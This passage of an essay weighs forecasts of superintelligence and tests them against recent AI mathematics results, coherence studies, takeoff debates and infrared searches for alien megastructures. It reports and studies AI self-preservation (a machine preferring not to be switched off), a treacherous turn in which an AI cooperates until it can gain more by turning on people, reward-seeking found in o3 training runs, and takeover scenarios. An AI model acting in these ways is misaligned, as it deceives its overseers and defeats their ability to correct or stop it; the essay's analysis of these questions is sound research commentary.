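The biological part of a merged mind would stay about the same while the machine part kept improving. If the two started out equal and the machine part doubled in ability every year, the brain would contribute less than 0.1% of the total after ten years. Kurzweil accepts that the machine part would dominate, but he still regards the result as human. Someone who disagreed that it was human could expect the same events and describe them as the end of humanity.

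The connection between brain and machine is another problem. Vinge estimated in 1993 that a link to the optic nerve might carry about a million bits a second, but said it would require an enormous web of very precisely placed electrodes. Adding a fast connection without giving up an existing sense would be much harder. Brain surgery would have to advance as fast as software for a merger to happen in time.

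In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, an editorial in *Science*, the Google researchers Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) expect people to stay involved for a different reason. They argue that intelligence has always been social, and they reject the idea of a single mind that raises itself to godlike intelligence. Language let people build on what others had already worked out, and writing, law and bureaucracy let institutions plan further ahead than any of their members. For example, a Sumerian scribe who kept the grain accounts didn't understand what the whole system did for the economy.

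They found something similar in an earlier study of two AI models that reason in writing before they answer, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. The models' reasoning often resembled a debate between different points of view, with questions and corrections, although nobody had trained them to do this. The researchers concluded that these debates explain the models' advantage on hard problems, because encouraging more of this conversation affected how well the models reasoned. They now expect AI agents to split into copies, divide up a task and recombine the results. They predict that intelligence would grow "like a city", with billions of people and perhaps trillions of agents working together in shifting groups.

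This is a good description of how many organisations already use AI, but it is less of an alternative to the earlier pictures than Evans and colleagues suggest. Vinge's superhuman minds were also societies of smaller ones, and Kurzweil, whose book they cite for the single godlike mind, expects humans to merge with machines. More importantly, a system can have many parts and still act as one. A model that reasons through internal debate still gives a single answer, and a singleton can contain any number of independent agents. Whether people have a say in the city would depend on its institutions, which is why the editorial proposes courts and markets for AI agents, and government AI systems to audit companies' AI systems.

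### The years in between

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) concentrate on the transition. They estimate that the research effort of AI systems is growing about 25-fold a year, because each year AI companies have 2.5 times as much computing power and use it ten times as efficiently. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. If these trends continued after AI research effort equalled human research effort, the total would grow 13-fold in the following year. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that AI would probably drive a century of technological progress in less than a decade.

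People would still make many of the decisions at their usual speed, even as events sped up. If the last century had happened ten times as fast, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that even if superintelligence shares our goals, the world would have to deal with new weapons, people who use AI to seize power, the rights of digital minds and claims to resources in space. Some of these problems would arrive before there was a superintelligence to help with them. They therefore reject the common view that everything depends on whether its goals match ours.

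Genewein and colleagues also expect a series of changes rather than a single step. They estimate that the cost of running a given AI task falls at least fourfold each year. At that rate, work that takes a billion dollars of computing today would cost just under $1,000 in ten years, even if AI became no more capable. Neither forecast requires a superintelligence with a particular goal, so both are more cautious than Bostrom's sphere, but they cover only the first years after the singularity. They would also matter little if a takeoff lasted weeks and left one machine in control.

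### Predictions that only sound bold

Yudkowsky's forecast is the darkest. He thinks that most possible goals leave no place for anything people value, so a superintelligence would almost certainly destroy us unless someone had found a way to give it the right goals. He argues that this forecast is fairly general, even though it sounds like a very specific claim about an unknown mind.

*Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc* (Yudkowsky, 2008) tells the story of an Australian whom a reporter asked about his chances of winning a new lottery. He said "Fifty-fifty," because he would either win or not. He treated the two possibilities as equally likely, even though "win" covers one combination of balls and "not win" covers millions. Telling him that he won't win may sound presumptuous, but it takes no special knowledge. Yudkowsky calls this kind of forecast an antiprediction. It sounds bold, but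 it only denies that the answer will fall in a small region of the possibilities that seems large because people focus on it so much.

His other example is aliens on television, who usually have two arms, two legs and five fingers on each hand. Someone who says that real aliens won't look human is only saying that life elsewhere won't have arrived at one particular body out of an enormous number. That forecast requires less knowledge of aliens than it seems to, and it gives no idea of what they do look like.

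Yudkowsky also antipredicts that aliens won't have a sense of humour, which was more controversial. In the comments, Carl Shulman replied that useful traits may evolve repeatedly. For example, rhyme seems like a human quirk, but any creature would find a poem easier to remember if hearing one word brought similar-sounding words to mind. Another reader answered that there are probably many other ways to solve the problems that humour solves, and that a solitary creature would have no use for it. Counting possible minds can't settle this disagreement, because it is about what evolution tends to produce.

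The forecast about human values has the same form. Suppose a future worth having needs ten ingredients, such as conscious minds, variety and freedom, and a randomly chosen goal has an independent 50% chance of including each. Only one goal in 1,024 would include all ten. The other 1,023 would be dangerous, not just disappointing, because of instrumental convergence. Bostrom points out that a superintelligence could see people as a possible threat, and that their bodies are certainly made of matter it could use.

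### How to weigh the possibilities

An antiprediction is only as good as its division of the possibilities, and one of Yudkowsky's examples shows the danger. On a two-gigahertz processor, 10¹⁵ sequential steps take about six days, and 10¹⁹ take about 160 years. He argues that an explosively self-improving AI will probably need fewer than 10¹⁵ steps or more than 10¹⁹, because the region between them "isn't all that wide a target". The explosion should therefore take less than a week or more than a century, and in the second case a faster AI would get there first.

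This works only if every tenfold range is about equally likely and the full range is very wide:

| Assumption about the number of steps | Under a week | In between | Over a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 1 to 10³⁰, each tenfold range equally likely | 50% | 13% | 37% |
| From 10¹² to 10²⁰, each tenfold range equally likely | 38% | 50% | 13% |
| From 1 to 10²⁰, each number equally likely | About 0% | 10% | 90% |

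Each of the three assumptions could be seen as assuming no prior knowledge, yet they give completely different forecasts. Yudkowsky admits that this is "a pretty naive version" of the argument about speed.

In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges makes a similar objection to the forecast about values. He compares the forecast to a creationist argument that proteins can't have evolved because only a tiny fraction of possible proteins work. Evolution keeps the proteins that work and modifies them, rather than picking proteins at random, and working proteins are often alike. For instance, the proteins that let people see red and green are about 96% similar, so one can fairly easily evolve from the other.

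Training also makes some goals more likely than others, because developers start from earlier systems, train new ones on text that people wrote and choose which behaviour to reward. The chance that an AI has a particular goal depends on how likely this process is to produce it, not on how many goals are possible. If training gave each of the ten ingredients a 99% chance of being present instead of 50%, all ten would be present 90% of the time. Bostrom's third ground also depends on how likely each goal is. The machine in the earlier example preferred to stay on in 90% of cases because all ten outcomes were equally likely to be its favourite. If training made it 80% likely that its favourite was the one in which it let its operators switch it off, the chance that it would prefer to stay on would fall to 20%.

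Gyges is right that the number of possible minds can't show that disaster is likely. His objection is weaker against the example of the aliens, because evolution isn't directed at the human shape, whereas AI developers are trying to produce systems that share at least some human values. Bostrom's first two grounds, design and inheritance, are reasons to think the developers might succeed. Current language models fit both only loosely, because their builders influence their goals but can't specify them exactly, and the models learn from human writing but aren't copies of human brains.

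But a better version of Yudkowsky's argument counts only the goals that fit the training. Many goals could lead a system to behave well in every situation that its developers test. Bostrom imagines a machine that cooperates with people for as long as this gets it more digits of pi, and turns on them once it expects to get more without them. Learning about human values from text wouldn't prevent this, since a system can understand what people want without sharing those goals. Gyges accepts that careless developers could cause a disaster, and doesn't claim that AI is inherently safe. To estimate how likely a disaster is, we would need to know which of the goals that fit the training a system usually ends up with. We would have to find this out through experiments, since we can't infer it from the number of possible goals.

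Each of these pictures also implies something that people could look for before a superintelligence exists:

| Picture | Prediction about the far side | Premise | What to look for beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge: merging minds | Minds have no fixed boundaries | Software can copy itself and share memories at high bandwidth | AI systems that pool their memories do better than separate ones |
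| Omohundro and Bostrom: instrumental convergence | Superintelligences with very different goals all gather resources | The same means serve most goals | Systems with unrelated tasks resist shutdown or take resources they don't need |
| Bostrom: singleton | One decision-maker controls the world | A lead in AI grows until nobody can catch up | The leading developer pulls further ahead of its rivals |
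| Yudkowsky: alien goals | Nothing that people value survives | Training rarely produces the goals its designers intended | Systems that behave well in tests pursue other goals in new situations |
| Hanson: competition | Most minds earn barely enough to keep running | Copying is cheap and many owners compete | Rivals catch up quickly, and pay for work that AI can do falls towards its running cost |
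| Kurzweil: merger | The most capable minds are partly human | Links between brains and computers keep pace with AI | Healthy people use implants that make them better at mental work |
| Evans and colleagues: social intelligence | Mixed groups of people and agents outthink any single mind | Intelligence grows through social organisation | Mixed groups beat the best single system that uses the same computing power |
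| MacAskill and Moorhouse: a fast decade | A century of new technology arrives in under ten years | AI research effort keeps growing about 25-fold a year | Research outside AI speeds up several times over while governments decide at their old pace |

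## Which of these predictions can be tested now?

Nobody can check most descriptions of life after a singularity until it happens. But there is already some evidence for or against four of the claims behind them: that progress will become harder for people to understand, that more capable systems will pursue their goals more steadily, that the rise to superintelligence will be sudden and stay inside one project, and that successful civilisations will expand visibly into space.

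### Can people still follow the mathematics?

In 1998 Vinge settled on the mild claim that superhuman minds would make progress less understandable. Mathematics is a good place to test this, because AI now proves theorems that people had failed to prove for decades, and because people can understand a proof to different degrees. They can know that it is correct, follow each step, or see why the theorem had to be true.

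The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is the hardest case so far. The hypothesis is that the zeros of a certain function, apart from some trivial ones, all lie on a single line, which limits how far the prime numbers can deviate from their expected pattern. When Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced on 20 November that he and Claude had proved it, he released about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer checks that every step follows from earlier ones, but no paper explaining the argument. Mathematicians usually need months to check a proof of this importance, but the organisations behind Lean confirmed this one by the next day, as Yates (2026) recounts in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026), a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, describes his own checks, including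 one in which a second, independently written checker went through 1,484,729 definitions and results without finding an error.

Mathematicians therefore knew that the theorem was true before anyone could explain why. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard, a leading advocate of computer-checked proof: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true."

They have made some progress since. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) maps the argument as fourteen components and sums it up in three sentences. A great deal of arithmetic produces an upper limit on certain sums over prime numbers. Analysis then shows that a zero to the right of the critical line would break this limit, and a symmetry of the function rules out zeros to the left as well. Experts understand the analysis and the symmetry well, so the difficulty is in the limit.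 Rubinstein's 265-page guide, written with the help of three AI systems, reduces the limit to thirteen hypotheses but doesn't prove any of them outright. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026), which appeared on 2 December, gives a much shorter derivation but also leaves out the key arithmetic. These accounts explain why the theorem follows from the limit, but not why the limit holds.

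Some of the difficulty comes from the proof's unnecessary length rather than from superhuman thinking. On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with colleagues at Anthropic and with Claude, posted a proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original length. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge had made the first version long partly for fun. Alpöge had said that a written version ran to over 250,000 pages, then admitted he was joking and gave the real figure as 60,000. He expected most of it to prove unnecessary. However, Claude also helped with the shortening, and the shorter proof may still be one that nobody understands, even though a computer can check it.

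Human mathematicians also produce proofs that few people can follow. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, for example, fills thousands of pages across hundreds of articles. We would expect any very long proof to confuse readers for a few weeks, whoever wrote it, so the confusion is only weak evidence for Vinge's claim.

Other AI results from the same autumn were much easier to follow. One concerns two basic problems in computer science. In 3SUM, the task is to find out whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero, and in all-pairs shortest paths (APSP) it is to find the shortest route between every two points in a network. The standard methods take time proportional to about n² and n³, where n is the number of items, and researchers had long assumed that no method could lower the exponents. An internal Anthropic model proved that both can be lowered. People understood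 its idea well enough to improve on it. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) simplified and strengthened the proof in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, bringing the exponents down to 1.9992 and 2.9995, and *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (2026) followed in the same month. For a list of a billion numbers, the 3SUM improvement saves less than 2% of the steps even if we ignore overheads, but the result matters because computer scientists had used the old assumptions to argue that many other problems can't be solved much faster.

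The invariant subspace problem is a more striking example, because it had been open for decades and the answer takes five pages. An operator here is a linear rule for moving the points of a space. The problem asks whether every bounded operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space must map some smaller closed subspace into itself, other than the one containing only zero. Claude proved that the answer is no by building a counterexample as the limit of simpler operators on larger and larger finite-dimensional spaces. *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) reports that an internal research model found the proof on 14 November, and that Anthropic's researchers then read it, confirmed it and worked with Claude on the wording. The Lean version has only 3,753 lines. The mathematician Cătălin Badea published a step-by-step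 explanation within days of the release on 2 December, according to *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026).

People also managed to explain an AI proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. But Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (October 2026) presented it as an exception among recent AI proofs, so proofs this easy to explain may not be typical.

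The number of results may be a bigger obstacle than the difficulty of any one of them. Li and colleagues report that OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts in 372 families of related results on 6 October, then withdrew three a day later because of a sign error. A specialist who needed two weeks to study each family would take about fourteen years to get through the release. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that the mathematician Terence Tao warned that results could arrive faster than people can review them. Vinge allowed in 2008 that people might keep up with a singularity if it was slow enough, but in mathematics they could fall behind even if they could understand every proof.

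De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof should be something people can share and learn from, so a correct but unintelligible argument doesn't qualify. This is partly a dispute about the word "proof", since the theorem is true either way. But mathematicians do want to know why a theorem is true, as well as whether it is. Tao has called for giving less prestige to finding the first proof of a theorem and more to finding the right one.

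In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Zador points out that the proof seems to have needed no new kind of mathematics. Tao had said in March that a problem like this would probably need one, or else a new connection between distant areas. Zador, who isn't a mathematician, compares Claude's approach to Deep Blue's search through millions of positions. If he is right, the proof came from a wide, fast search through ideas people already had, which is closer to Vinge's weak superhumanity than to the strong kind. We can't be sure yet, because nobody has fully explained the arithmetic at the centre of the proof.

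Chess offers a more controlled test, since programs have been far better than people at it for years. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut and colleagues (2023) searched AlphaZero's internal activity for patterns that influenced its moves. They kept those that were unusual in human games and that a weaker version of the program could learn from examples. Four elite grandmasters chose moves in positions that illustrated these patterns, studied AlphaZero's moves, and then tried new positions. All four matched AlphaZero's moves more often after the lesson. The experiment shows that people can learn some of what AlphaZero has learned, but not how much, because the researchers selected the patterns partly for being teachable. Four players are also too few to measure the size of the effect.

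These results show that a mind can be better than people at something and still produce work they can follow. They are less informative about a mind far ahead at everything. Alpöge guided much of the work on the Riemann hypothesis himself, and by his own account Claude "far outpaced" him only near the end. Mathematics is also unusual because a program such as Lean can check a proof that nobody understands, whereas there would be no such program to confirm that a superintelligence's plan for the economy was good.

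### Do more capable systems pursue goals more steadily?

Forecasts that a superintelligence will get what it wants assume that it keeps wanting the same thing. We can test this in current systems by looking for contradictions in their preferences. For example, no single scale of value can explain the choices of someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea. They might pay a little for each swap and end up with their original drink and less money.

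Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for these circles in language models. They described hundreds of possible outcomes, asked each model many times to choose between two of them, and swapped the order to cancel any bias towards the first option. They then gave each outcome x an average value μ and a spread σ, and fitted these numbers to the choices with the formula

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

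where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For example, if the averages differ by 1 and each σ² is 0.5, the model should choose the better outcome about 84% of the time. A good fit means that one scale explains most of the choices.

The fit improved as models became more capable, and less than 1% of cases in the largest models involved circular preferences. Larger models also valued a gamble closer to the average value of its possible outcomes. When choosing freely instead of comparing two options, the largest models picked the outcome with the highest fitted value more than 60% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues took this as evidence that value systems emerge as models grow.

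The data don't fully support that conclusion. A model that must pick one of two options has no way to indicate indifference, so a tiny but consistent leaning can look like a real preference. Stating a choice is also much easier than working towards it for a week. The experiment shows that bigger models give more consistent answers to short questions, which is necessary for steady goals but not sufficient.

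In 2023 the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed the "hot mess" theory, which holds that more intelligent agents behave less coherently. He asked one group of people to rank animals, people, organisations and AI systems by intelligence, and another group to rank them by how consistently they pursue a goal. The things ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence. The survey mostly measures opinions, and people may notice more contradictions in things they know well.

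Hägele and colleagues (2026) turned the idea into a measurement in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They gave models the same task many times and divided the average error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error that remains after averaging all the attempts, so a system that steadily pursues the wrong goal has high bias. Variance measures how much the attempts differ, and it is high when a system fails in a new way each time. Incoherence here means the share of total error that comes from variance. The tasks included science questions, programming and questions about safety, and the models included Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini.

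The longer a model reasoned, the more incoherent its errors were. Larger models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy tasks, but on hard tasks their errors were about as incoherent or more so. Hägele and colleagues suggest that failures of very capable AI may therefore look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

However, incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise while a system becomes more reliable. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 30 and a variance of 10, which makes its incoherence 25%. A larger model with a squared bias of 4 and a variance of 4 has an incoherence of 50%, but its behaviour varies less and its total error is a fifth as large. An agent like the larger model would be better at reaching its goals, and so a more effective opponent.

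The two sets of results also conflict less than they seem to. The choices in *Utility Engineering* are short and easy, and Hägele and colleagues also found that larger models were more coherent on easy tasks. The disagreement concerns long, difficult work. A superintelligence would find easy many tasks that are hard for current models, so to predict its coherence, we would need to know whether tasks become easy for AI faster than people give it longer ones.

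Neither study shows which goals training produces. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark and colleagues, July 2026) addressed this question. It was a joint project of OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception. Developers train models with reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the model's attempts and training strengthens whatever scored well. A model with the goal of helping its users will usually behave the same way as one with the goal of scoring well, because the grader is supposed to reward help. To tell the two apart, the researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single training run without safety training. They taught each version that its grader would reward one thing and that its users or developers wanted another, then observed which it did. Versions from later in the run more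 often did what they had been taught the grader would reward.

This design is better than watching for cheating, because a model can cheat by accident or because it misunderstood the task. But it covers only one training run, and developers normally add safety training before they release a model. The researchers also put the beliefs into the model artificially. A model that worked out for itself what its grader wanted might behave differently.

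*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, published in December 2026 by van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, gives a mathematical account of why traits spread in this kind of training. It predicts that if the amount of computing stays fixed, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. To see why this is plausible, suppose there is enough computing for 10,000 practice attempts. If they all take place in one environment, all 10,000 can reinforce a trick that works only there. If they are spread evenly over 100 environments, only 100 can reinforce that trick, but every attempt can still reinforce the habit of working out what the grader wants.

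If that is right, developers face an awkward choice, because they vary the training to make models more general. The argument is about how training selects strategies and doesn't depend on how intelligent the model is, so it should apply to more capable systems better than a measurement of today's models would. It would not apply to a superintelligence built another way, such as by copying a brain. Knowing that a system tends to seek reward during training also isn't enough to predict what it would do once nobody was grading it, which is the situation the most pessimistic forecasts describe.

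### Was the rise sudden, and did it happen in one place?

In 2008 Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed about whether one AI could leave the rest of the world behind. They also disagreed about many smaller questions, and some of these now have answers:

| Question | Yudkowsky in 2008 | Hanson in 2008 | What has happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which comes first, designed AI or copies of human brains? | Designed AI | Probably copies of brains | Designed AI |
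| Is Cyc, a database of common sense that people entered by hand, a promising route? | No | Yes | No |
| What does a general AI mainly need? | A few deep insights into its design | A huge store of knowledge | Huge amounts of text and computing power |
| Who will build it? | Perhaps one small project | Many competing developers | Several large companies at similar levels |
| What happens once AI improves itself? | One system may pull ahead within weeks or less | Gains spread through the economy | Not known yet |

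Yudkowsky was clearly right about the route to advanced AI. Hanson was closer on what the systems would need, and 1a3orn, a LessWrong writer who scored the debate in 2023, also judged Hanson closer on this. Neither Yudkowsky nor Hanson expected large neural networks trained on internet text to be the first systems to do such a wide range of work.

In 2017 Yudkowsky claimed that AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that started with only the rules, gave his view some support. After three days of playing against itself, it won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. It had a fairly simple design and used no human games, so in Go at least, insight and computing had replaced accumulated knowledge. Hanson replied that a program for one game is little evidence about general intelligence. Later language models mostly support Hanson's position, because they depend so heavily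 on what people have written.

Progress has also come from several sources at once. Genewein and colleagues attribute the growth in effective computing power to cheaper hardware (about 1.5 times a year), more investment (2.5 times) and more efficient algorithms (3 times), which multiply to roughly a tenfold increase every year. They attribute most of the gains in algorithms to many small changes rather than a few breakthroughs. This favours Hanson's picture, because a rival can copy small changes one at a time without having to make the same great discovery.

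Rivals do learn from one another quickly. OpenAI previewed its reasoning model o1 in September 2024, and about four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek matched it on several tests with an openly available model. Work on the invariant subspace problem is a smaller example. In October OpenAI published a construction for a related but easier problem. Matemáticas y sus fronteras reports that Claude read a version of the construction on 5 November while working on its own proof, and completed the proof nine days later using a different way of joining the pieces.

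Yudkowsky expected one project to break away once AI does the work of improving AI. People still do part of that work, so all this evidence comes from before that point. Because there are several strong competitors now, a single project is less likely to be alone at the start, but a small lead could still grow afterwards. Outsiders also can't measure the lead well. The model that found the invariant subspace proof was internal, and the public heard about its result eighteen days later.

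In a second dispute, both sides gave probabilities. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who helped develop the training of models on human feedback, expects a more continuous takeoff than Yudkowsky. In late 2021 they looked for a near-term event they disagreed about and chose the International Mathematical Olympiad, the hardest mathematics contest for school students. Christiano gave less than an 8% chance that an AI would perform at gold-medal level by the 2025 contest, while Yudkowsky gave at least 16%.

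In July 2025 systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42, exactly enough for gold. Yudkowsky had given an AI gold at least twice the probability that Christiano had, so the likelihood ratio is at least 2 in his favour. A reader who had trusted them equally before would now have reason to trust Yudkowsky's way of forecasting about twice as much on this evidence. If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been about 0.92 to 0.84 in Christiano's favour, which is very weak evidence. Both men thought gold unlikely, so the result is not a triumph for either.

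Christiano had also put the chance of an AI solving the hardest problem in one of those contests, which normally meant the sixth, at less than 4%. Neither system solved the sixth problem in 2025. Progress toward gold was faster than Christiano expected, but it wasn't especially sudden. Google DeepMind's systems had earned a silver-medal score of 28 points in 2024, one point short of gold that year, though they took up to three days on some problems.

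A contest for teenagers is a poor model of a takeoff, because its problems have definite answers and winning gold doesn't help a system win the next contest. Christiano has suggested a more direct test. He calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and the world economy is growing at only a few per cent, so this test hasn't begun. Its result may also come too late to be of much use.

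### Has anyone else expanded?

Bostrom's prediction of a growing sphere of machinery also applies to superintelligence built elsewhere in the universe. If superintelligence usually spreads across space, and other civilizations built it before us, we might be able to see what it has done. This is the only test that could involve real superintelligences instead of the much weaker systems we have now.

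Waste heat is the best thing to look for. In 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson pointed out that a civilisation could use nearly all its star's light by surrounding the star with machinery, but would have to give off that energy as waste heat. Machinery at about room temperature glows most strongly at infrared wavelengths near ten micrometres. The star would therefore look too dim in visible light and too bright in the infrared, whatever the civilisation used the energy for.

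In *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*, Griffith, Wright and colleagues (2015) looked for galaxies in which a civilisation turns much of the starlight into waste heat. They used data from WISE, a NASA space telescope that mapped the sky in the infrared. Among about 100,000 galaxies, they found none where the share could be more than 85%. About fifty were unusually bright in the infrared, but dust around young stars can explain that. A civilisation that used a tenth of its galaxy's light could easily have been missed.

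In *Project Hephaistos II*, Suazo and colleagues (2024) compared the visible and infrared light of about five million stars in our own galaxy. They looked for stars with extra infrared light and removed those with ordinary explanations, such as young stars in dusty clouds. Seven candidates remained, all small, cool stars. Later that year, Ren, Garrett and Siemion found radio sources very close to three of the seven. These sources are probably distant, dusty galaxies that lie behind the stars and supply the extra infrared light.

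So the searches have found no convincing sign of large-scale engineering. How much this counts against Bostrom's prediction depends on how many civilisations there were to see. Let N be the average number that we would expect to have reached superintelligence near enough and early enough for us to see the results, and let p be the share of them that expand visibly. If they arise independently, the probability of seeing none is

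P(none) = e^(−Np)

Suppose every one of them expands, so that p is 1. If N is 5, the chance of seeing nothing is only 0.7%, so seeing nothing would be strong evidence against the prediction. If N is 0.01, that chance is 99%, and we would learn almost nothing about p from the searches.

Now suppose these two values of N are equally likely. The chance of an empty sky is then about 50% if everyone expands and 100% if nobody does, so the likelihood ratio is only 2. Better telescopes could hardly raise it, because half of the probability is on a universe with almost nobody in it. Someone already confident that superintelligences expand should mostly conclude that N is small. In this example, their probability for the emptier universe would rise from 50% to more than 99%.

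A small N is quite believable. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) considered how uncertain scientists are about each step from a star to a technological civilisation. For instance, reasonable estimates of the chance that life begins on a suitable planet could differ by many orders of magnitude. Multiplying a single best guess for each step often gives a galaxy full of civilisations, but when Sandberg, Drexler and Ord used the full range for each step, they found a 39% to 85% chance that we are alone in the observable universe.

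There may also be expanding civilisations that we can't see yet. If one starts at a distance D and expands at speed v, its light reaches us after D/c, where c is the speed of light, and its ships arrive after D/v, so we can see it coming only between those two times. If it starts a billion light years away and expands at 90% of the speed of light, we can't see it for the first billion years, and its ships arrive about 110 million years after its light does.

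The same reasoning applies to where a civilisation began to spread, if we know only that it was close enough for its first light to have reached us by now. Ignoring the expansion of the universe, the fraction of those places from which its ships would not have arrived yet is 1 − (v/c)³, where v is the ships' speed and c is the speed of light. That is 88% at half the speed of light, 27% at nine-tenths and 3% at 99%. We probably wouldn't be here to look if the ships had already come, so fast expansion leaves few places from which anyone could observe it.

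Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) built a model on this idea in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*. They argue that humanity appeared surprisingly early in the history of the universe, and that this makes sense if expanding civilisations will soon fill the space where later ones could otherwise have arisen. They estimate that such civilisations already control 40% to 50% of the universe and might reach us in 200 million to 2 billion years. An empty sky fits this model and a universe in which we are alone equally well, so the infrared searches can't distinguish between the two.

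The lack of any sign of alien civilisations is poor evidence that AI destroys the civilisations that create it, though it is sometimes cited as such. A machine that destroyed its makers and then collected resources for its own goal would be as visible as one that served them. If anything, the lack of signs counts slightly against the existence of either kind of machine, and in favour of the view that civilisations never get that far or choose to stay small.

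## How good have forecasts of superintelligence been?

People have been predicting dates for superintelligence since the mid-20th century, and some of those dates have passed.

### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

At the end of his 1965 paper, Good called it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but nobody did. In *Some future social repercussions of computers*, Good (1970) still expected one within a few decades and suggested starting an association to deal with the dangers.

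One miss doesn't discredit a forecaster who claimed only better than even odds. Suppose Good meant 60%, and a sceptic at the time would have said 10%. Good then gave a 40% chance to what happened and the sceptic gave it 90%, so the likelihood ratio is 2.25 in the sceptic's favour. The Mathematical Olympiad result favoured Yudkowsky over Christiano by about the same ratio.

Good was more confident about hardware, but he was wrong about that too. He wrote that large computers would "surely" run at a billion pulses a second by 1980. The Cray-1, the best-known supercomputer of the late 1970s, ran at 80 million, and commercial processors didn't reach a billion until 2000. He was much more accurate about how people would try to build an ultraintelligent machine than about when they would succeed. He expected the first one to use a very large artificial neural network, do many things in parallel,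 be good with ordinary language and learn from reward and punishment, much as a child does. Apart from his suggestion that the artificial neurons might communicate by radio, this is a fair description of today's language models.

The AI pioneer Herbert Simon was optimistic before him. Open Philanthropy (2016) quotes a 1957 talk in which Simon said that machines that think, learn and create already existed, and that their abilities would grow rapidly "in a visible future". Nobody can score that forecast, because he gave no end date.

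Vinge named years to avoid this problem, but he gave two forecasts, and people usually remember the safer one, that superintelligence would arrive between 2005 and 2030. It did not arrive before 2005, and 2030 has not yet passed. He called the range reasonable again in 2003, in notes he added to the essay that appear in *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2013). However, he also wrote in 1993 that he believed it would happen "during the next thirty years", which meant by 2023, and that forecast failed. A blog post, *How’s that Singularity coming along?* (2006), quotes both statements.

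Vinge's window from 2005 to 2030 is 25 years wide, so an arrival inside it would be only a moderate success for his forecast. Someone in 1993 who thought superintelligence was certain to arrive within a century, and equally likely in each year, would have given the window a 25% chance. If Vinge would have given it 80%, an arrival by 2030 would favour his forecast over that one by a ratio of 3.2 to 1.

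Neither of Kurzweil's dates has arrived yet. His forecast of human-level AI by 2029 is fairly easy to score, because in 2002 he publicly bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass a strict version of Turing's test by then, with judges questioning each contestant for two hours. His forecast of a singularity in 2045 is harder to score. He means a merger of people and computers sixteen years after machines reach the human level, whereas Vinge's singularity starts as soon as a smarter-than-human mind is driving progress. An archived copy of Wikipedia's *Technological singularity* contrasts Kurzweil's 2045 with Vinge's "some time before 2030", as if both dates were for the same event. By Vinge's definition, Kurzweil's singularity would probably begin not long after 2029, so the two men hardly disagree.

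### Vinge's symptoms, 33 years later

We can use Vinge's lists of signs to check his argument before 2030. He expected automation to reach higher-level jobs and cause real unemployment, and only the first part has happened. AI now proves theorems and writes most of the code at some AI companies. But Benjamin Todd, a writer who follows AI forecasts, notes in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) that there have not yet been large effects on employment or output. At the end of 2025, people were using AI for 5.7% of work tasks.

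Automation has also happened in a different order from the one Vinge described. He expected machines to take over drudgery first and then progressively harder work, leaving the productive work to a "steadily smaller and more elite fraction of humanity". In mathematics, AI reached elite-level work while plenty of ordinary office work had yet to be automated. A machine that can do the most difficult part of a job may still be unable to do the whole job, so signs in research and in the labour market can appear years apart.

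Vinge also thought ideas would spread faster. In 1993 he guessed that the time a radical idea took to become commonplace had fallen from decades to about eighteen months. Todd has an example that seems to fit, but it is evidence of how fast AI improved and is little evidence of how fast ideas spread. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict that AI would soon solve a major open problem in mathematics. Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". In September 2026 AI solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven problems with a million-dollar prize for each.

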